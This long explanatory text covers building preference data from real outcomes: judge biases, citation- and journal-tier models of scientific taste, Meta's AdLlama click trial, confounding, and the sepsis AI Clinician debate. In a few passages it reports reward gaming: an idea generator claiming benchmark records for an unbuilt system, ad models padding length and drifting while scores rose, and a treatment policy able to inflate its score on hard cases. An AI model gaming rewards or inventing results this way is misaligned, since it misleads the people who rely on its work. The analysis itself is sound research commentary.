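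Language-model judges can make this mistake even when they are given the reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of judge biases, calls it "fallacy oversight", where the judge overlooks errors in the steps because the final result is correct. In a small comparison in *MM-OPERA* (2025), two models could both get a 4 for their final answers, while a judge that scored each step gave them 1.3 and 1.8.

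DPO needs a single winner, so anyone using separate marks has to decide how much each one counts. Cui and colleagues used only the judge's overall rankings. They don't know which part of the advisories drove the improvement and leave that question for future work.

The developer should have the reasons for a judgement marked by two judges, one who knows the outcome and one who doesn't. One judge shouldn't give both marks in turn, because earlier scores influence later ones. Separating the marks is easier with a language model than with a person, because the developer can start a fresh call that contains neither the outcome nor the other mark. Christian and Mazor recommend this approach instead of telling the model to ignore a fact.

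A pair is more reliable when two marks agree on it. In the 60–40 example, the outcome picks the better adviser in 69% of the comparisons that have a winner. Suppose a blind judge picks the better adviser 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to luck. The two will then agree on 58% of those comparisons, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A judge who knows the outcome probably has the same taste in prose as the blind judge and may make the same mistakes, so it is better to compare the blind mark with a resolver's finding or a score than with another overall opinion.

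A blind mark shouldn't be used alone, since it is a foresight judgement with all the weaknesses of the television buyer's first rating. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a judge without outcomes that gave its highest rank to the adviser with the worst results, because that adviser wrote fluently and recommended too many interventions. (The results there came from a simulated standard, on one task.)

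Blind marking doubles the number of judge calls, and keeping only the pairs on which the marks agree discards 42% of the decisive pairs in the example. Some of the discarded pairs may be the most valuable, such as those where a blind judge dismissed an unusual argument whose conclusion turned out to be right. An expert could review a sample of them. None of the studies above trained a model on pairs selected this way, so the benefit is still theoretical.

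A developer can also test for outcome bias with little effort, using a method modelled on Fischhoff's false endings. The developer gives the judge the same advisory twice, once with the real outcome and once with an invented opposite one. The mark for the claim should change. If the mark for the reasons changes just as much, the judge is probably deriving one mark from the other. The test works best when the outcome reveals little about causes, because a record that explains the result can legitimately change a judge's view of the reasons. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a related design, in which a model assesses other people's estimates with and without seeing the true value.

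The order of the candidates should be random, or the judge should see both orders. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, judges favoured the first answer on every criterion. They gave the same verdict in both orders in only 62% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. *MM-OPERA* found no systematic advantage for any position, so the problem varies with the judge and the task. Randomising the order requires no extra calls and turns the bias into noise. Running both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes more of the error, but it doubles the calls again and could discard a third of the pairs.

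Experts should grade a sample as well. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert checked their judge. Reading the judge's explanations is not a substitute, because they may omit what decided the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and treats such shifts as unfaithful when the judge's justification doesn't mention the label.

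Expert grading takes a lot of work. In Chen and colleagues' check, three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated each of 1,372 decisions, making 4,116 ratings, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. To make the most of this effort, the researchers oversampled the cases the judge had flagged, then weighted the results to represent all cases.

Experts also disagree with each other. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions. Their agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can't expect a judge to match experts closely on a question that divides them. Some of the experts should also grade without knowing the outcome. Otherwise, the sample will only show whether the judge agrees with grades that hindsight may have influenced.

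The last step is to discard cases where the outcome provides little information, as Turtel and colleagues did with events that their resolver couldn't settle. Cui and colleagues left 130 of their 365 test windows out of the directional accuracy figure because the price had moved by no more than 1%. They don't describe a similar filter for the training pairs, so a rise as small as 0.2% may have decided some of them.

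Filtering out flat weeks can remove a large share of the data, 36% in the share-price test. It can also train the model badly, because a model that never trains on flat weeks gets no credit for predicting one. A developer could instead keep the flat weeks, treat competing calls of "rise" and "fall" as tied, and use the other marks to choose between them. The developer should set any such rule before seeing which candidates it favours.

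### When a grade is usable

An answer can be graded usefully only if it made a claim that the outcome could contradict. "The price may come under pressure if sentiment weakens" fits almost any week. A rally that fades is only a little better, since it was the most likely scenario in both Claude's bullish advisory and the student's bearish one. Asking every candidate for a direction, a probability and a date solves much of this problem before grading starts.

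The record must also show why the outcome happened, or the judge can't use hindsight to grade the reasons. Cui and colleagues asked their judge whether the forces an advisory identified had driven the price, but gave it only a chart with five more days of prices and volumes. If the company had published poor earnings that week, the chart would show the fall but not its cause. A judge with just the chart can only consider whether the advisory's explanation fits the result, which is the mistake Fischhoff's readers made. An engineer's report on a failed bridge or a pathologist's report on a tumour lets the judge check the reasons. For share prices, the developer could add the week's news or have the blind judge grade the reasons.

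Finally, the judge must be able to read the record. A good record can matter more than a good judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that saw only a system's output with judges that also saw the source material. On one error-finding test, where a perfect score is 1, the most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source and a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. But the share-price judge received its outcome as a chart, and several commercial models did poorly at reading charts. A developer can ask the judge to state the week's change in price before it grades, and compare the answer with the actual figure. If the judge often gets it wrong, a table of prices would work better.

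A judge can read the record correctly and still give the wrong grade. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge was grading whether an AI agent had moved a database successfully, and confirmed for itself that all 200 rows had arrived. It still gave the agent a failing grade after seeing a false note from an earlier "expert" screening. The judge's prompt should therefore contain the record of what happened and no one else's opinion of it.

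## Citations and clicks: building preference pairs from what happened to published work

Researchers can grade any number of advisories against the same week of share prices, but a paper's citations or an advertisement's clicks are a measure of that one item only. A new research idea or advertisement written by a model has no outcome until someone carries out the idea or runs the advertisement. A preference model therefore has to learn what tends to succeed from old work and apply it to new work.

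Published work succeeds or fails for many reasons besides its quality. A paper from 2012 has had ten more years to collect citations than one from 2022, and an advertisement for pizza may get more clicks than one for office space. If the pairs mix such items, the preference model learns to favour older papers and pizza advertisements. Those preferences match the data, but they don't help anyone choose between two sentences about the same office.

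The remedy is to pair items that are alike in everything except what the model is to judge. Suppose that a paper's reward is the sum of a part due to its age ($a$), a part due to its field ($f$) and a part due to its idea ($q$). For two papers of the same age and field, the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is

$$r_A - r_B = (a + f + q_A) - (a + f + q_B) = q_A - q_B$$

The effects of age and field cancel when the two papers share them, just as the hard-to-compute term cancels in DPO. Any other difference between the papers, such as how famous their authors are, still contributes to the gap between them, and the preference model can't separate its effect from that of the idea's quality.

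### Matching papers by field and date

Researchers have tried to predict citations for well over a decade. According to *MIRAI* (2026), early systems relied on hand-picked features of a paper's content, authors and venue. Such systems are of little use for improving an idea that nobody has written up, because it has no venue. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge whose only inputs are titles, abstracts and publication dates, then used it to train a second model to propose ideas.

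They started with 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. They paired papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, and kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. For example, they would exclude a pair with 100 and 75 citations because the lead is only 25%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

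Tong and colleagues' judge, Scientific Judge, reads two abstracts, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it predicts will have more citations, rather than outputting a reward. They trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per pair and scoring each attempt 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge had not trained on. In each pair, one paper led the other by at least 32 citations and at least 50%. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0%. Before training, the smallest model scored 5.3%, so it must have chosen mostly by position. If it chose by position on all the pairs it didn't get credit for, its accuracy would have been about 53% with each answer scored separately. Training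 raised its score to 61.9%, but much of that gain may come from the model no longer choosing by position.

The version with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much more general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6%. The difference is 11 pairs out of 1,000 and could easily be chance. Scientific Judge was ahead in mathematics and physics but four points behind in computer science, as one might expect since its training data is mostly physics.

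On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, the same version scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. Tong and colleagues started from a model released before some of these papers appeared, so its training data can't include evidence of those papers' success. On the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory can't explain the gain. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when these papers were at most eleven months old, so the test measures early popularity, not lasting influence.

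The judge's training transfers only partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained it on computer science alone, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on every field in the training data. That data included no biology, but on 160 pairs of biology papers, the fully trained judge got about nine more pairs right than the untrained model.

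### Differences that remain within a pair

Scientific Judge isn't given the authors' names, but an abstract can still reveal who wrote it. In one published example, the judge correctly prefers a paper on a training algorithm to a paper on generating training data, giving as its reason that algorithms stay useful for longer. Several of the winning paper's authors also wrote the technical report on Qwen3, a widely used family of language models, so their next paper might have attracted attention whatever it was about.

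Tong and colleagues tested for this with 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer scientist among their authors, came out in the same quarter and belonged to the same subcategory. Another 245 pairs matched papers closely by topic, using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Training improved the two main versions of the judge by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Fame and topic therefore don't explain most of what the judge learned, though they may explain some of it. (The author pairs also had smaller gaps in citations, which makes them harder.)

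The judge also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from a machine-learning conference. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the median gap between the paired papers' scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Tong and colleagues had removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then paired papers from the top tenth of each year's ratings with papers from the bottom tenth.

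Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. Two papers in the same subcategory may pursue different goals, so a judge can choose between them by the popularity of the topic or by how the abstract phrases its results. The second shortcut is especially harmful when the judge evaluates new ideas, because a proposal, unlike a finished paper, has no findings to report. If the judge has learned that strong results attract citations, a model trained on its judgements can do well by inventing results.

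Kale and colleagues therefore had a language model extract the goal and idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers and leave out the results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same precaution, using a prompt for a description of the proposed method and how it works, without any evaluations or benefits.

Kale and colleagues graded papers in five bands by citations per year, instead of pairing them. A six-year-old paper with 60 citations averages 10 a year, which puts it in the middle band of 5 to 15. The top band starts at 40. Their reward model put a paper in the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and was at most one band off 90.6% of the time.

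This only partly answers their own objection. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the reward model never learns from two ideas for the same goal. The bands are also the same for every topic, so a routine paper on a fashionable topic can still get a high grade. Matching by field at least removes the largest differences in popularity between topics.

### Journal rank as the outcome

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reject citations for different reasons. Citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' contacts, and they don't exist yet when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. Gong and colleagues instead used the journal that accepted the work as the outcome. With experts' help, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short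 pitch containing its research question and theory, without its methods, results, authors or journal. Then they trained small language models to predict the tier from the pitch, using 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field.

The test articles all appeared after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. Scores for the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Training three models in all eight fields took 72 hours on a graphics processor and cost about $80 in fees.

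In management, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate the 120 test pitches. Excluding 31 ties, their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven leading language models averaged 31.1%, and the best of the trained models scored 59.2%.

These figures exaggerate how much better the trained model is at telling good pitches from bad ones. Six of the eleven language models never put any pitch in the lowest tier, so they misjudged every pitch that belonged there, a quarter of the total. When the task was to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training and 84.3% after it. The untrained models could evidently rank the pitches fairly well, but didn't know where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. The editors had similar trouble, since their agreement on the order was moderate but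 their agreement on the exact tier was close to zero. This is another advantage of pairs, because comparing two items doesn't require knowing the scale.

Acceptance by a journal is an outcome of the pitch, but it is also a foresight judgement, because editors decide before anyone knows whether the finding will hold up. A model trained on their decisions learns what editors accept, much as a model trained on triage levels learns to agree with hospital staff. What editors accept changes over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent management pitches, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles also predicted the top tier about 50% too often. The data leave out work that no journal published, so the model is not trained on the ideas that failed completely.

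### Ideas that nobody has carried out

Tong and colleagues' second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. In training, it writes eight ideas for each paper. A small version of Scientific Judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins. This converts the judge's pairwise choices into the numerical scores that GRPO needs.

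All eight ideas start from the same paper, so they are better matched than the papers used to train the judge. But the instructions allow the model to move to other tasks or fields, so it may still win by choosing a fashionable topic.

To test the result, Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained models each propose an idea for 200 papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea had more potential. The larger trained model won 81.5% of the votes, and 83.0% on another 200 papers from later in the year. Nobody carried out its ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so there were no citations or other real outcomes to judge them by.

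The most useful comparison is with a control model, which Tong and colleagues trained in the same way but with verdicts from a judge that had never trained on citations. The control beat the untrained model 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second, so most of the improvement over an even split didn't depend on citations. Training on the verdicts of almost any competent judge made the ideas more attractive to the panel, and the citation data added 8.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.5 on the second.

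Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. However, the panel's members may have learned from their training data which of those papers became well known, and the abstracts report results. The panel has neither advantage when it judges a new proposal. It also received the same instructions the reward model was trained with, so the test may partly measure how well Scientific Thinker had adapted to those instructions.

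Kale and colleagues trained an idea generator on their citation grades and tested it in a similar way. They asked three models whether each new idea was impactful compared with the idea in a real paper on the same goal. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas, but GPT-5.1 approved only 19.9% of the same ideas. Both rated the trained generator above the untrained one, so training may have improved the ideas, but the percentages don't measure how many would succeed. One of the generator's proposals describes a system for detecting fake faces and includes a claim that it set records on two standard tests, although nobody had built it. Removing results from the training data hadn't prevented this.

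Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, guard against such claims more directly. Before scoring an idea, they have another model rewrite it in neutral language, and they deduct points if the original presents expected results as established. They also stopped using citations and instead trained five reward models, each on the ratings of a single rater (two PhD researchers and three language models).

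Their results give a reason to distrust panels of language models. A reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings correctly predicted the other researcher's preference in about 75% of pairs of ideas. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings was correct for 54% of one researcher's pairs and 46% of the other's. A panel's approval may therefore reveal little about what researchers would want to work on, though two people are too few to settle the matter and the language models used a more detailed rating scheme. The two researchers preferred the trained generators' ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, a lead that chance would produce about 8% of the time. These were also foresight judgements, since nobody tried the ideas out.

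### Advertisements that differ only in their text

An advertisement can reach readers within hours, so a developer can find out whether new text works. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this in early 2024. An advertiser types a text, and a language model called AdLlama suggests variations that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. AdLlama started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small and old by today's standards, but the experiment still matters because it tested generated text on real readers.

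The training data came from an earlier tool that let advertisers submit several texts of their own for one advertisement, while everything else, including the image, title and intended audience, stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues kept texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They paired texts from the same advertisement and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of showings that led to a click) as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs, matched far more closely than the pairs of research papers.

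They also tried training a reward model directly on each text's click rate, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. An invented example shows why. Suppose two texts for a restaurant get click rates of 5.0% and 4.6%, and two for an estate agent get 1.2% and 1.0%. A model that used only the type of business, and predicted 4.8% and 1.1%, would account for 99% of the variation in these four numbers without learning anything about writing. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both texts in a pair are for the same business, so only the wording differs.

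On unseen pairs, the preference model picked the winner about 57% of the time. Scientific Judge scored 82.7%, but on a very different task. Jiang and colleagues' tight matching removes the easy clues, and they don't describe any minimum gap between winner and loser, so luck decided some of the pairs. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times, the better text comes out ahead only about 64% of the time, so even a judge that knew both true rates would do no better than that.

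PPO then trained the language model to write texts that the preference model scored highly. The full objective was

$$\text{preference score} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model} - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

Jiang and colleagues added the last term because the model tended to write texts that were too long. The two texts in each pair shared an image and audience but could differ in length. If longer texts won even slightly more often, the preference model would score them higher, and the language model could raise its score just by adding words. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, adding 50 tokens (words or parts of words) increases the overall score only if it raises the preference score by more than 0.5. After too many training steps, the texts also became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising. The team therefore chose an earlier version, using a second preference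 model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

The trial ran for ten weeks and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Jiang and colleagues randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest a model trained only to imitate selected examples of good advertising. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative increase from under 1% to about 13%, so the trial is stronger evidence that AdLlama raised click rates than of the size of the increase.

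Some of the gain could have come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which gave Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from, and that system favours whichever variation performs best. The trial also doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better than the advertisers themselves, because both groups had an AI tool.

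Even so, this is much stronger evidence than exists for the research ideas:

| Trained system | Outcome used in training | Preference model tested on real outcomes | Generated work tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker | Citations | Yes, 82.7% of pairs right | Three language models |
| Kale and colleagues' idea generator | Citations per year | Yes, 48.0% in the right band | Three language models |
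| Gong and colleagues' evaluators | Journal tier | Yes, 55.0% to 85.5% at best, depending on the field | Nothing generated |
| Gu and colleagues' idea generators | None, only ratings | No | Language models and two PhD researchers |
| AdLlama | Clicks | Yes, about 57% of pairs right | A trial with 34,849 advertisers |

The preference model with the lowest accuracy on pairs is the only one whose generated work succeeded in a real trial. A high score on old pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether new work will succeed, partly because the score depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. For research ideas, a comparable trial would pay researchers to carry out a random sample of proposals from the trained and untrained models, without telling them which model wrote each one. Tong and colleagues suggest implementing some of the ideas in future work.

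### What citations and clicks leave out

A citation count doesn't show whether the citing authors agreed with the paper. Suppose a paper announces a cheap treatment for a disease, and 50 groups cite it to report that they couldn't reproduce the result. If it is paired with a careful and correct study that has 20 citations, the gap is wide enough for the pair to enter Tong and colleagues' training data, with the first paper as the preferred one. The judge then learns to prefer the kind of claim that turned out to be false. Authors can also raise their counts by citing themselves and their friends.

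Citations favour crowded topics too, even within one field. Suppose one topic produces 2,000 papers a year and another 100. A paper cited by 2% of the papers on the first topic gets 40 citations a year, while one cited by 20% of the papers on the second gets only 20. The second paper mattered to a share of its topic ten times as large, but the preference pair would rank it lower. Training an idea generator on such pairs could steer it away from neglected problems, and if many researchers used it, the crowded topics would grow and the bias would get worse. Matching papers by topic size as well as field would help. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their field categories are coarse.

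Other records can capture some of what citations miss. *SciImpact* (2026) sets up comparisons within a field based on citations, awards, patents, media coverage, and the uptake of code, datasets and models. A developer could use these comparisons to check whether a judge trained on citations also recognises work that people put to practical use. None of these measures establishes that a finding is true. For that, the developer would need attempts to repeat the study, which are much rarer.

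Clicks are also an indirect measure, because most advertisers want sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click rates are only a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on. At a click rate of 3%, 2,000 showings produce 60 clicks. If 2% of those clicks lead to a sale, that is about one sale, far too few to compare two texts.

A text can get more clicks but fewer sales. Suppose 3.3% of people shown one text click on it and 1.8% of those who click buy, while a plainer text has rates of 3.1% and 2.0%. The first text is labelled as the preferred one in the pair, but it sells 5.9 items per 10,000 showings and the second sells 6.2. Jiang and colleagues call their result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report clicks and not sales, so the claim assumes that the extra people who clicked were about as likely to buy as the others.

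The data reflect the reader's interests even less. A click from someone who was misled and left annoyed counts as much as a click from someone who found what they were looking for. A click is an outcome for the advertisement but only a foresight judgement of the product, so exaggeration can attract clicks just as it raised the television buyer's first rating. Returns and complaints would reveal some of the cases where buyers were misled, as would asking a small sample of buyers a month later whether they were glad they had clicked. A developer could reserve those answers for checking the trained model instead of trying to collect enough of them to train on.

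## Advice that changes the outcome

An advertiser can compare two texts by showing them to similar groups of readers and counting the clicks on each. A doctor choosing between two drugs for one patient can't make that comparison, because the hospital can record only what happened with the drug the patient took. The unknown result of the other drug is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had someone followed a different answer.

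Cui and colleagues' judge ranks all K advisories against one week of prices, so every candidate is compared with the same outcome $o$. This step doesn't work for treatments, because each treatment $y$ has its own outcome $o(y)$ and the record contains only one of them.

### A better drug with a worse record

In an invented example, a hospital has treated 200 patients, each with one of two drugs. The percentages are the true cure rates, so luck does not affect the example.

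| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases cured | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Severe cases cured | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All cases cured | 66 of 100 (66%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Drug A has a higher recovery rate than the other drug for both mild and severe cases, but a lower rate overall. This is because the doctors gave A to most of the severe patients, who were less likely to recover on either drug. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of treatment and the result.

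If a developer randomly pairs patients who took drug A with patients who took drug B, and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one patient recovered, that patient will have taken B in 65% of them. A preference model trained on these pairs learns to recommend B, the worse drug.

The correction is to compare the drugs within each group and then weight the groups equally, since the hospital saw 100 patients of each kind. A then averages (90 + 60) / 2, or 75%, and B averages (85 + 50) / 2, or 67.5%. Pairing mild cases only with mild ones and severe cases only with severe ones also corrects the comparison, and A then wins about 60% of the pairs in each group.

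If the hospital didn't record severity, the developer has only the bottom row of the table. Nothing about 66% and 78% looks suspicious, and data from many more patients would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Even when severity is recorded, the developer can't go back to ranking both candidates by one patient's outcome. Suppose a judge compares "give A" with "give B" for each patient, and favours the drug the patient took if it worked and the other drug if it didn't. Among the 100 mild patients, "give B" wins 70 times, because 68 patients recovered on B and 2 failed to recover on A. Most mild patients recover on either drug, so the judge mainly favours whichever drug doctors already prescribe more often.

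### Random assignment, weighting and estimated effects

The most dependable remedy is to choose at random among acceptable answers. If a coin toss decides which of two drugs each patient gets, both drugs get the same mix of mild and severe cases on average, even if nobody records severity. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a version for language models. Two models each prepare a response to the same prompt, and the user sees one of them at random and rates it. The user never has to compare two long conversations, and the data also include the features of the unseen response.

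Such a trial assumes that one person's advice doesn't affect another person's result. If a navigation assistant sends half the drivers in a town down the same side road, the road will jam, and the advice will look worse in the trial than it would if only a few drivers received it. The developer also has to compare people by the advice they received, not by whether they followed it, because people who follow advice may differ from those who don't.

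A trial also takes many cases. A hospital would need about 570 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 75% and 67.5% at the usual threshold of significance. Even then, it would learn only averages. With those cure rates, the share of patients whom A would cure and B would not could be anything from 7.5% to 32.5%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that many arguments about cash bail depend on such individual counterfactuals, for instance whether bail itself deters a particular person.

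When a trial isn't available, the developer can weight each recorded case by the inverse of the probability that the doctor chose that treatment. Doctors gave A to one in five mild patients, so each of those patients counts five times. They gave it to four in five severe patients, so each of those counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of cures is 18 × 5 + 48 × 1.25, or 150 out of 200, which is 75%, as before. The method works only if every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. The estimate also becomes erratic when that chance is small, because one patient may then count a thousand times.

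If a language model gave the original advice, the developer can log the exact probability of each answer. But a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so the developer first has to sort the answers into a limited set of actions, such as "raise prices" or "give a low dose".

A third option is to fit a model that predicts the outcome of each treatment, then use it to estimate the result that nobody observed. Many researchers combine this with weighting in a "doubly robust" estimate. For drug A, the estimate for one patient is

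$$\hat\mu_A(x) + \frac{T_A}{e_A(x)}\left(Y - \hat\mu_A(x)\right)$$

where $\hat\mu_A(x)$ is the predicted chance of a cure with A, $e_A(x)$ is the probability that a patient like this receives A, $T_A$ is 1 if the patient did and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the model wrongly predicts an 80% cure rate for mild patients on A. The 20 who took it did 10 points better than predicted, each counts five times, and the average over all 100 mild patients rises by 10 points to the correct 90%. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

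It does not protect against a missing confounder, because both parts rely on the same records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several existing methods assume the records account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

### Bail decisions and differences that arise by chance

Bail is the classic case of selective labels, the problem that also left the untested heart patients without a diagnosis. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that only released defendants have a recorded outcome, so a model trained on them predicts who will reoffend among the people a judge thought safe enough to release. This is a narrower prediction than its developers intended.

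*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) considers an algorithm that recommends either release without payment or money bail. Whenever the algorithm disagrees with the judge, in either direction, the outcome of its recommendation is missing. These are the only cases in which it could improve on the judge, so the missing outcomes are the ones a developer most needs.

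Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them miss their trial. If it had released everyone, anywhere from 140 to 440 could have missed trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only ranges when the judge may have seen something that isn't in the file. It gets a single figure only by assuming that the missing outcomes are random given the recorded facts, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

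Researchers can get around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises two studies, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), that used courts where cases reach judges more or less at random. Their method, called contraction, starts with the people whom a lenient judge released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800 of another 1,000. An algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and hypothetically detains them. The court recorded outcomes for the remaining 800, so researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 800. In these studies, algorithms reduced reoffending more than some of the judges did.

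Contraction can only test whether an algorithm would have been right to detain more people than the most lenient judge does. It can't be used to evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even that judge detains.

A hospital could use differences between doctors in a similar way. If one doctor usually prescribes A and another B, and patients see whoever is on duty, comparing the two doctors' patients removes most of the influence of severity. This works only if the doctors don't differ in anything else that affects recovery. If the one who prefers A is also quicker to spot complications, A will look more effective than it is.

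### Treatment advice learned from hospital records

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became the best-known test of learning treatments from patient records. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It divided the records into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states of health.

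Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. In separate data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. The second finding is weak evidence of a benefit, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients who keep getting worse. Deaths would then be more common when doses departed from a typical pattern, whether or not that pattern was good treatment.

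Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most runs of the original analysis, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. The scoring gave weight only to patients whose actual treatment agreed with the policy being tested. Few very sick patients go untreated, so the no-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI system could raise its score in the same way by disagreeing with doctors on hard cases, since deaths in those cases would count against the doctors but not the system.

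Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score came from healthy patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own result. On average, their system recommended higher vasopressor doses than the doctors gave, so its result didn't come from withholding treatment. They had also limited it to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation.

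The reply answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the 750 states captured everything the doctors considered. In almost a third of the states, the system recommended a dose that doctors chose at most 5% of the time. Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the system does little to resolve the dispute, because they used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Both groups agreed that the system wasn't ready for use on patients.

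A recent version uses a language model trained without outcome data. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate doctors' doses from a written list of the patient's measurements. The model gives a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A separate numerical model, the critic, was trained on whether patients survived. Every four hours, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model, sets aside any for which the critic's two internal estimates differ too much, and picks the remaining suggestion with the highest estimated value.

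This limits how far the system can depart from ordinary practice. If the language model assigns a 20% probability to the dose the critic scores highest, that dose appears among the eight draws 83% of the time. At a 1% probability it appears 8% of the time, and at zero probability it never appears.

On 500 test patients, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the doctors. The difference of 0.214 has a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300, but the system's estimate is probably too high. The scale runs from −1 for death to +1 for survival, shrunk by 1% for each four-hour step. These patients had about ten decisions each, so if all of them had survived, the value would have been about 0.92. A value of 0.881 therefore implies that about 2% would have died (6% without the shrinkage), compared with the 15.2% who did. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent six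 deaths in seven. Pei and colleagues warn against reading the values as changes in mortality.

The weights probably caused the trouble. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose half the time at each of ten decisions. Only one patient in 1,024 will then have received the recommended dose every time, so a test set of 500 might include none. Pei and colleagues had to cap nearly half of the weights. Their estimate for random dosing was −1.498, which is impossible on this scale, while a second method that relies on predicted outcomes gave +0.395. The second method also favoured the system over the doctors, but by 0.118, about half the first method's margin.

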